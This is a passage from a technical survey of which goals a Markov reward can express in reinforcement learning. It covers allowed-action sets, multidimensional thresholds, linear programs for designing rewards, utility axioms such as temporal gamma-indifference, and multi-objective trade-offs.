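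Less artificial tasks have the same problem. In Abel and colleagues' summary of the work, a robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and should go all the way around it, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both routes are optimal, both directions are optimal in every square on the route. A robot that steps clockwise out of the corner, steps back, and repeats this forever therefore earns as much reward as one that completes the circuit.

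Another example in the paper is the instruction "always move in the same direction", with one acceptable policy for each of the four directions. If the agent can start in any square, a reward that makes all four policies optimal makes every direction optimal in every square, so moving at random is optimal too. If the agent always started in the middle of the grid and never slipped, its position would show which way it had set out, and a reward could penalize turning. Even then, the four policies would not be the only optimal ones, because what a policy does in squares it never reaches doesn't affect its reward. For the same reason, no reward can make π₂₁ acceptable and π₂₂ unacceptable in the earlier environment with an unreachable second state.

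The correct move for the robot circling the obstacle depends on which way it was going, which its position doesn't record. A richer description of the state would solve the problem. In the exclusive-or task, if the state also records the previous action, a reward of 1 for switching actions and 0 for repeating one makes exactly the two intended behaviors optimal. Bob can begin with either action but must then alternate. In terms of the original states, this reward depends on history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using their method for finding rewards to detect when a description of the state is insufficient for the task.

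### Every optimal set is a choice of allowed actions

All these examples link what the agent does in one state to what it does in another. Skalse and Abate prove that only such links prevent a Markov reward from singling out a set of policies. If each state has a non-empty set of allowed actions, some Markov reward makes the policies that use only those actions exactly the optimal ones. Conversely, every set of optimal policies under a Markov reward can be described by allowed actions in each state.

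For the first half of the proof, they extend their 0 and −1 reward for a single policy, giving 0 for every allowed action and −1 for any other. The second half starts with an arbitrary reward. Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and it is the same for all optimal policies. A policy is optimal exactly when it always picks an action with the highest Q* in the current state, so the allowed actions in each state are the ones with the highest Q*.

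Optimal here means optimal from every state. If only the value from the start state counts, a policy that uses forbidden actions only in states it never reaches is also optimal.

If every policy reaches every state, the result gives a test for the equal version that can be done by hand. The test is to count the different actions that the acceptable policies take in each state and multiply the counts. A reward can make exactly these policies optimal if and only if the product equals the number of acceptable policies. For π₁₂ and π₂₁, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, but there are only two policies, so no such reward exists. For π₁₁ and π₁₂, the product is 1 × 2 = 2, so a suitable reward exists. It makes action 1 the better choice in A and both actions equally good in B.

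A Markov reward can therefore also make a randomized policy optimal, but never the only optimal policy, so it cannot require the kind of randomness needed in rock, paper, scissors. Skalse and Abate put these results in an appendix because they prefer to define a task as a ranking of policies, and their main theorems concern which rankings a reward can express.

### Several rewards with thresholds

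Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asked whether several rewards together can single out behaviors that one reward cannot. Each reward comes with a threshold, and a policy is feasible if its value under each reward is at least that reward's threshold, even if it doesn't maximize any of them. The rewards realize a task if all acceptable policies are feasible and no unacceptable ones are.

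Miura's conditions use the policies' occupancy measures, which are points in space. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages.

- One reward is enough if and only if the convex hull of the acceptable policies does not overlap with that of the unacceptable policies.
- Several rewards are enough if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. The number of rewards never has to exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

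A reward and its threshold divide the space with a flat boundary. A single boundary can separate the hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies only if they don't overlap. Several boundaries can each cut off a different unacceptable policy, as long as that policy lies outside the hull of the acceptable ones.

In the exclusive-or task, the two hulls are the diagonals of the rectangle. They cross in the center, so one reward is not enough. Two rewards are enough because neither π₁₁ nor π₂₂ lies on the diagonal between π₁₂ and π₂₁. In Miura's example, the first reward gives 1 for action 2 and has a threshold of 2, while the second gives −1 for action 2 and has a threshold of −8. A policy meets both thresholds if its expected discounted number of uses of action 2 is between 2 and 8. That number is 0 for π₁₁, 4.74 for π₁₂, 5.26 for π₂₁ and 10 for π₂₂.

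If all the policies in a task are deterministic, their occupancy measures are corners of the polytope, so several rewards are enough unless the task separates policies with the same occupancy measure.

Randomized policies weaken this result. A policy that tosses a fair coin in each state to choose its action uses action 2 five times on average and passes both of Miura's thresholds, although it doesn't use each action in exactly one state. Adding more rewards would not exclude it, because its occupancy measure is halfway between those of π₁₂ and π₂₁, so it passes every threshold that both of them pass. A learner that can randomize could therefore satisfy all of Alice's constraints without doing what she wanted.

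Miura notes that the condition for a single reward matches the range version of a set of acceptable policies, because the acceptable policies need not tie. The table shows the result of each test for all 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies in the two-state environment.

| Acceptable policies | Number of such sets | One reward, equal version | One reward, range version | Several rewards with thresholds |
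|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two that differ in one state | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two that differ in both states | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Three policies | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All four policies | 1 | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |

### Computing a reward for a task

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For the equal version of a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

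1. List the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards r(s,a).
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require each fringe policy to be worth less than that by at least ε.
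5. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return the rewards. If not, report that no reward realizes the task.

Doubling all the rewards doubles ε, so the program also needs a cap on the size of the rewards.

If π₁₂ is the only acceptable policy, the fringe is π₁₁ and π₂₂. The constraints are

4.74 (r(B,2) − r(B,1)) ≥ ε and 5.26 (r(A,1) − r(A,2)) ≥ ε.

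With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible ε is about 9.47, and the +1/−1 reward for π₁₂ achieves it. π₂₁ appears in no constraint, but its value is lower still. The exclusive-or task has the same fringe. The program requires π₁₁ and π₂₂ each to have a value at least ε below V*, so their values add up to at most 2V* − 2ε. But their values must also add up to 2V*, so ε cannot be positive.

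The fringe keeps the program small. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but the fringe of each one contains only the 40 that differ from it in one state.

The constraints can safely ignore all the other unacceptable policies because of a standard fact called policy improvement. From any policy, one can reach a policy that is optimal from every state by changing the action in one state at a time, without the value ever falling. If such a path started at an acceptable policy and left the acceptable set, the first policy outside would be a fringe policy at least as good as an acceptable one, which the constraints forbid. The path therefore ends at an optimal policy inside the set. Single changes that preserve the value also connect all the policies that are optimal from every state, so by the same argument they are all acceptable. A path that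 starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore also end inside the set, and the last unacceptable policy on it is on the fringe. That fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one, so the starting policy, which is no better, is too.

The range version needs one inequality for each pair of an acceptable policy and a fringe policy. For a policy ordering or a trajectory ordering, the program has one constraint for each comparison Alice makes. In every case, the running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description itself can be too large to write down, as a complete ranking of 3.5 billion policies would be.

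### Rewards with only a few possible values

Linear programming requires rewards that can vary continuously, but designers often prefer simpler ones, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Abel and colleagues prove that this restriction can make a suitable reward much harder to find. In their version of the problem, Alice lists comparisons between policies, and the reward must be 0 or 1 and depend only on the next state. Deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known.

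The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. In the puzzle, each variable is either true or false, and each clause lists three statements about the variables, at least one of which must be true. In the reward design problem, the agent chooses one action, and each action leads at random to one of several final states. An action's value is the average reward of those states.

Each variable has two final states, one for true and one for false. An action that leads to each of them half the time must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1. Exactly one of the two states must therefore have a reward of 1, and that state determines whether the variable is true or false. Each clause has an action that leads to its three statements with equal probability. This action must be better than a guaranteed reward of 0, so at least one of the three statements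 must be true. The reward functions that satisfy all these comparisons correspond exactly to the solutions of the puzzle.

Some tasks avoid this difficulty. Skalse and Abate's construction uses only the rewards 0 and −1, so if the reward can depend on the state and action, two values are enough whenever a Markov reward can make exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Additional values matter when Alice also cares how the suboptimal policies are ranked.

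### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she has a list of candidates with the same states and actions, she can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which finds a reward that works in every candidate if there is one. Such a reward may not exist, even if the task has a suitable reward in each environment separately.

Abel and colleagues prove this for rewards that depend only on the state. In both of their environments, the agent moves from the start to state X or state Y with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the two actions swap effects. The task is to take action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. In the first environment, this brings the agent to X and keeps it there, so X must have the higher reward. In the second,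 the agent ends up staying in Y instead, so Y must have the higher reward.

The conflict disappears if the reward can depend on the action. A reward of 1 for action 1 in X and for action 2 in Y, and 0 otherwise, works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that rewards on state–action pairs could fail in other cases, and policy orderings provide an example. Suppose Alice ranks π₁₁ first, π₁₂ and π₂₁ equal second, and π₂₂ last. Let d_A be how much more reward action 1 gives than action 2 in A, and let d_B be the same difference in B. In the environment where the agent alternates, the tie requires 5.26 d_A = 4.74 d_B. In another environment, the agent also starts in A but moves to A or B with equal probability after every step. The expected discounted visits are then 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B, so the tie requires 5.5 d_A = 4.5 d_B. Each equation has positive solutions, which give the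 right ranking in that environment. Both equations hold only if d_A and d_B are zero, and then all four policies tie.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice needs to know precisely which environment Bob will be in. That is good advice for state rewards and for rankings. But if she only wants certain actions in certain states, and can reward the actions themselves, she doesn't need to know the environment as precisely.

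### How often rewards fail in practice

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are common, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, and ran the linear program on each set. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from one another.

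In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward. The range version succeeded clearly more often than the equal version. Success became rarer as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

The allowed-actions result explains both trends for the equal version. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of policies. If every policy reaches every state, only the 324 pairs that differ in a single state can be the optimal set, or one in ten. For sets of three policies, only 108 out of 85,320 can be, or about one in 790. Random sets are a harsh test, though. When people accept several policies, it is often because some choice doesn't matter to them, and a Markov reward can express indifference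 about the action in a particular state.

A second experiment checked that an agent can learn from the rewards the program produces. It used a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire made a safe move at right angles to the direction of progress and relied on slips to carry it forward. Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

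With the designed reward, the agents quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, they ended up slightly further from both acceptable policies. The experiment measured success by similarity to these two cautious policies, so it favored the reward designed for them. Abel and colleagues note that neither reward is necessarily better and that the two convey different objectives.

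## 2019 to 2023: the preferences that a Markov reward can represent

Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that no Markov reward could express. Two years earlier, other researchers had begun studying what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a suitable reward to exist. These conditions, called axioms, apply to rankings of everything that might happen, not only to a list of acceptable policies.

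### Four axioms about preferences

The starting point is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Their theorem needs four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

- Completeness. For any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies this, but someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy does not.
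- Transitivity. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. The shared part of the lotteries makes no difference.
- Continuity. If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

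Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. Continuity gives a way to construct u. If the apple has utility 1, the chocolate has utility 0, and a 70% chance of the apple with a 30% chance of the chocolate is as good as the banana, then the banana has utility 0.7. The only changes to u that preserve how expected utility ranks lotteries are adding a constant to all utilities and multiplying them all by a positive number.

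If the outcomes are sequences of events, the four axioms allow each sequence to have a utility unrelated to the others. Further axioms are needed to guarantee that these utilities break down into a reward for each step.

### A discount that depends on the action

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) applied the four axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and added three more. The first requires policies that produce identical behavior to be equally good. The second, dynamic consistency, requires the ranking of future plans to be the same just before an action as just after it. The third requires that what happens far enough in the future stops mattering.

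Together, these axioms imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) · E[U(s′,Π)],

where s′ is the next state. The proof compares two ways of evaluating the plan Π, before and after the action. By dynamic consistency, both give the same ranking of plans and of lotteries over plans, so the two utilities can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is R(s,a) and the multiplier is Γ(s,a). The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every action, and it can even exceed 1 in places as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

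Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis's results follow if, for example, heading down at once from the high path is worth 70 and waiting one step first is worth 60. The same two plans are worth 80 and 70 from the middle path.

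With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −20. This wrongly ranks the middle path above the high path, and no other fixed discount below 1 corrects the order. A variable discount can reproduce all the values, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 on the middle path.

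For any fixed discount below 1, Pitis constructs a reward that makes the best policy optimal and gives it the right utility. Only the ranking of inferior policies is wrong. This fits the earlier finding that a single deterministic policy is easy to express with a reward.

### A multiplier beside the reward

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar formula with a single extra axiom. Their outcomes are finite histories made up of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Their axiom, memorylessness, says that putting the same past in front of two lotteries never changes which one is better. The utility of a transition t followed by a history h is then

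u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h),

with m(t) positive and the empty history worth zero. Even when preferences about the future don't depend on the past, a reward alone may not represent them. Each transition may also need a multiplier for everything that comes after it.

A traveler values a beach at 10 and a museum at 4. Falling ill on the way subtracts 1 and halves the enjoyment of whatever follows, so the whole trip is then worth 4 with the beach and 1 with the museum. The traveler still prefers the beach, as memorylessness requires, but illness has narrowed the gap from 6 to 3. A reward that is simply added up can't represent this, because illness would lower both values by the same amount and leave the gap at 6.

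The additivity axiom rules out such cases. Under it, if two lotteries are equally likely to begin with a certain past, replacing that past in both must not change which is better, even if the rest of the lotteries differ. Suppose one lottery gives the traveler an even chance of the beach or nothing, and the other an even chance of the museum or a dinner at home worth 4. After a smooth journey, the first has the higher average, 5 against 4. If the journey brings illness, the averages are 2 and 2.5, so the preference reverses, which violates the axiom.

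When additivity holds, every multiplier can be set to 1, and the formula becomes u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h). Utility is then an undiscounted sum of rewards, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step can simulate a constant discount γ.

### Settling the reward hypothesis

In their 2023 analysis of Sutton's reward hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues define a history as a sequence of observations and actions. The environment need not be Markov, and the agent may see only part of it. A goal is a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories, so it can be stated without knowing which environment the agent will face.

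Two assumptions connect such a goal to policies and rewards. First, one policy is at least as good as another if the distribution of histories it produces is at least as good at every step from some point onward. Second, a reward expresses the goal if comparing policies by their expected discounted total reward, over all sufficiently long horizons, gives the same ranking. The discount may vary with the transition, so the theory covers discounted, episodic and average rewards.

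If the reward may depend on the entire history, the four axioms are already enough. The reward for a transition can be the change in utility that it causes, u(h·t) − u(h), and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. A Markov reward sees only the latest transition, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries F and G,

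1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·F) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · G ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·G) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · F.

Here t·F means t followed by F, and ∼ means that the person is indifferent. In terms of utilities, the axiom is equivalent to

u(t·F) − u(t·G) = γ(t) · (u(F) − u(G)).

Putting t first must therefore shrink every difference in utility by the same factor. The axiom uses lotteries because a ranking alone doesn't show how much better one thing is than another.

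Suppose F is worth 10, G is worth 4, and t has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9. Then t·F is worth 2 + 9 = 11 and t·G is worth 2 + 3.6 = 5.6. The left lottery is worth (11 + 0.9 × 4)/1.9, and the right lottery (5.6 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9. Both equal 14.6/1.9, or about 7.68, so the axiom holds for this pair.

The exclusive-or task violates the axiom. Suppose switching actions is worth 1 and repeating an action is worth 0. Let F be action 2 in the second state and G be action 1 there. After action 1 in the first state, F is better by 1, so the axiom requires u(F) to be greater than u(G). After action 2 in the first state, G is better by 1, so u(G) must be greater than u(F). No choice of discounts satisfies both conditions. Bowling and colleagues also identify this task as a violation, but they mention only one of the two possible first actions, and both are required for the contradiction.

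Two policies that differ only in a state they never reach produce identical histories, so a task that favors one of them violates the first assumption instead.

The main theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

is a utility function for them. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

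The proof starts with the utility function u that the first four axioms guarantee, shifted so that the empty history has utility zero. If r(t) is the utility of t alone, applying the fifth axiom with F equal to h and G equal to the empty history gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) · u(h), which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h. Writing this for two histories and subtracting gives the fifth axiom.

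The table compares the possible forms of utility. It includes path-obliviousness, an axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh under which only the start and end states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics.

| Added to the four axioms | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number for each history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) positive |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
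| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end state) − φ(start state) |

### How much the theorem settles

The theorem identifies the preferences that a Markov reward can represent, given the assumptions about what a goal is and how rewards add up. It doesn't show that every goal worth having satisfies the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues say it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the result under those assumptions but questions whether the hypothesis captures the goals of living things. It takes their ultimate goal to be their own persistence.

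Abel and Ho compare reward to a language. These assumptions help determine what rewards mean, because the same rewards can express different preferences under different rules for combining them. With no discount, the sequence 0, 0, 4 is better than 3, 0, 0, because the totals are 4 and 3. With a discount of 0.5, the totals are 1 and 3, so the first sequence is worse. Abel and Ho regard the assumptions of Bowling and colleagues as one natural choice among several. Other choices might suit goals such as keeping a total within a range.

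The **completeness** axiom requires that any two options be comparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some values can't be compared without specifying in what respect. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about the axiom themselves, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). Dropping only this axiom leaves a partial ranking, in which some pairs have no order. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete.

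The axiom allows indifference, but judging two options equally good is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between two careers should prefer whichever one adds a small raise, whereas someone who can't compare them may remain undecided. A single number per outcome can represent indifference but not this inability to compare.

The best-known challenge to the independence axiom is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so independence requires the same answer in both. Bowling and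 colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by separating goals from the behavior of people pursuing them. That reply is weaker when people stand by their choices after hearing the argument for independence.

Goals with constraints also violate independence. Suppose a company wants to maximize profit while keeping expected emissions at or below 5. Plan F earns 10 but emits 8, which breaks the limit, so the company prefers plan G, which earns 4 and emits 2. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the company carries out its plan or shuts down, earning and emitting nothing. Expected emissions under F fall to 4, so the company now prefers F.

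Bowling and colleagues object that such a company is inconsistent over time. It would choose F before the toss, but if the coin came up in favor of operating, it would want G. They find it hard to see why a possible future should call for different behavior once it becomes certain. The company could answer that its limit was always on the average over both results of the toss, so the result that didn't happen still counts and the original plan stands.

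A more recent defense, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), applies the independence axiom to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own choices. This allows for the bonus that many learning algorithms add for entropy, or randomness in the agent's choices. With a bonus weight of 1, an agent choosing uniformly at random among three actions worth 1 each gets a value of 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1, whereas the full axiom would make any lottery over them worth 1. Under the narrower axiom, the bonus represents the value of having options. Deriving its exact form takes further axioms, including a strong one that ties how often the agent picks an action to how much value would be lost by removing it.

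Someone who puts safety first may refuse to accept any chance of a catastrophe, however small, for any ordinary benefit. This preference violates continuity, because no lottery between the benefit and the catastrophe is exactly as good as having neither. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a reward with two components can represent such preferences, where the second component matters only if the first is tied.

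**Indifference over time.** The fifth axiom can fail even for a sum of ordinary rewards. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that cares about work and play. Each day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and each day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Play is worth more today, but tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.27, so delay reverses the preference, which no γ(t) allows.

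| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that a Markov reward can't consistently combine objectives with different discounts. The proof assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the four axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Under these assumptions, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values, and every objective with a non-zero weight must have the same discount as the combined preference.

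### Enlarging the state

The usual reply to failures of the fifth axiom is that the state leaves out something relevant. In the work and play example, the missing information is how much each objective's weight should have shrunk since the start. Pitis multiplies each weight by that objective's discount after every step, which requires adding only one number per objective to the state. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

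This makes the agent consistent by letting its first preferences govern all later ones. Pitis doubts this is right over long periods, because people's preferences change and later generations shouldn't have to carry out the wishes of earlier ones. A proposed compromise gradually reduces the influence of past weights.

The traveler's problem also disappears if the state records illness, since the beach can then have a reward of 5 for a sick traveler and 10 for a healthy one. More generally, Pitis's 2019 paper treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. Even a finite environment can then have infinitely many states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a construction for problems with a fixed number of steps and proves that the construction keeps no more memory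 than the preferences require. A reward machine, which adds a finite memory to the reward, can express some history-dependent goals, but *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that it cannot express one that depends on an unlimited count of visits.

If the state can hold the whole history, the fifth axiom is no longer a restriction, and the hypothesis follows from the other four. But this can require an enormous number of states. With two actions per step, there are more than a million possible action sequences after 20 steps, and a learner that treats each as a separate state can't apply what it learns in one to another. Adding history to the state is most useful when a small addition is enough, such as the previous action in the exclusive-or task.

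More memory doesn't repair violations of the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that wants a high total reward with low variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, and a Markov reward can make this behavior optimal if the state records the first payment. But the goal violates independence. With a penalty of 4 times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. Recording more of the history can't fix this ranking, because the variance depends on outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

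## 2022 to 2024: goals that no Markov reward can rank correctly

The axioms determine which preferences a Markov reward can represent, but checking a particular goal against them is hard. Skalse and Abate worked out direct tests for three kinds of goals: balancing several rewards, avoiding risk, and keeping options open. They found that a Markov reward can express almost none of these goals, though this result depends on a strict definition of expressing a goal.

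### Why ask for a complete ranking?

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including randomized ones. Training seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward has to correctly rank the flawed policies that training does produce. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same standard. They add that a ranking contains more information than a set of acceptable policies, which doesn't order the policies inside or outside the set.

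However, designers seldom need a reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. Training visits only a small fraction of all policies, yet a reward fails the test if it misranks a single pair, no matter how small the mistake or how unlikely the pair is to come up.

Suppose a goal puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. A fast, careful policy scores 1 for safety and 5 for speed, a slow, careful policy scores 1 and 0, and a reckless policy scores 0 and 10. If the reward is 105 times safety plus speed, their values are 110, 105 and 10, which is the right order. A policy that is reckless 1% of the time and otherwise fast and careful scores 0.99 for safety, so it should rank below the slow, careful policy, but its value is higher, at 109. A larger weight on safety makes such mistakes rarer but never eliminates them.

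If training reaches the optimum, this reward produces exactly the right behavior. In any finite environment, a large enough weight on safety does the same. If training stops a little short, the learner may end up with the policy that is reckless 1% of the time, which scores higher under this reward than a slow but safe one. The stricter standard therefore matters most when training ends far from the optimum. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by approximating a goal with a reward that ranks some policies wrongly.

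### Several rewards at once

Suppose there are k rewards, and let V₁(π), …, V_k(π) be a policy's values under them. An objective is any rule that ranks policies by these k numbers. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then so does a weighted sum

r(s,a) = w₁r₁(s,a) + … + w_k r_k(s,a)

with fixed weights, some of which may be negative.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure. If two policies have the same k values, the objective ranks them equally, so a reward that reproduces the ranking must give them equal value. The value under that reward therefore stays constant whenever the occupancy measure changes in a direction that leaves all k values unchanged. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the k values, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

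The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group. Suppose that the group and each of its members have utility functions, and that any two lotteries with the same expected utility for every member also have the same expected utility for the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the rewards take the place of the members' utilities. Their theorem needed a separate proof because Harsanyi's covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, whereas an environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and policies produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

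The theorem rules out several common objectives, except in degenerate cases.

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, with later rewards breaking ties | All non-trivial rewards rank policies in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Max-min | By the lowest of the k values | One reward has the lowest value under every policy |
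| Threshold count | By how many values reach their thresholds | Each threshold is one that all policies meet or none do |
| Constrained | By the first value until it reaches a threshold, then by the second | The two rewards rank policies identically, or all policies meet the threshold, or none do |

A Markov reward can't reproduce a ranking of policies by how many of k thresholds they meet, because that ranking has at most k + 1 levels. If a reward gives two policies different values, some randomized policy has each value in between, so the reward's ranking has infinitely many levels. Subramani and colleagues point out that some lexicographic objectives rank policies in a way that no function from policies to numbers can reproduce, whether or not it comes from a reward.

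### A max-min goal in numbers

The earlier example of a day spent on two projects becomes a small max-min problem if the goal is to make the lower of the two expected progress figures as high as possible.

| Policy | Expected progress | Lower figure | Value with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Second project only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Split the day | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.9 |
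| Toss a fair coin to pick one project | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

Under any reward, the coin toss's value is the average of the two single projects' values. Max-min ranks the single projects equally, so a reward that reproduces this ranking must give all three policies the same value. But max-min ranks the coin toss above the other two, so no reward can reproduce the full ranking.

The coin toss beats splitting the day, even though it always leaves one project untouched, because this objective averages over the coin toss before taking the minimum. Taking the minimum first gives the coin toss 0 and the split day 0.45. A Markov reward can express this version by assigning 0.45 to splitting the day and 0 to the other options. Over several days, the reward would need a record of past progress, because the project that is behind changes.

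Skalse and Abate say max-min fails because the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. This explanation fits the version that takes the minimum before averaging. For the version that averages first, an agent that can randomize doesn't need this history. According to *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019), randomized policies that depend only on the current state can achieve every optimal trade-off if all the rewards have the same discount.

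### Do weighted sums miss some trade-offs?

Developers often train language models on a weighted sum of rewards, for example for correct, short and clear answers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that fixed weights provably miss some of the best trade-offs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another, and the Pareto front is the set of value combinations these policies achieve. Lu and colleagues say that weighted sums can't find the parts of the front that curve inward. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this limitation well known, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses it to argue against single-number rewards.

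Whether the front can curve inward depends on which policies are available. If the person with two projects must choose an option outright, splitting the day is Pareto optimal, but no weights favor it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example with deterministic policies. If the person can decide by coin toss, splitting the day is no longer on the front, because the coin toss does better on both projects on average.

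The same is true in general. When all randomized policies are available, the set of attainable values is convex, like the set of feature expectations, so the front has no inward curves and every point on it is optimal for some weights. Lu and colleagues cite *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) for their claim, but it concludes that policies found with linear weights are sufficient when stochastic policies are allowed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore addresses the question separately for each class of policies.

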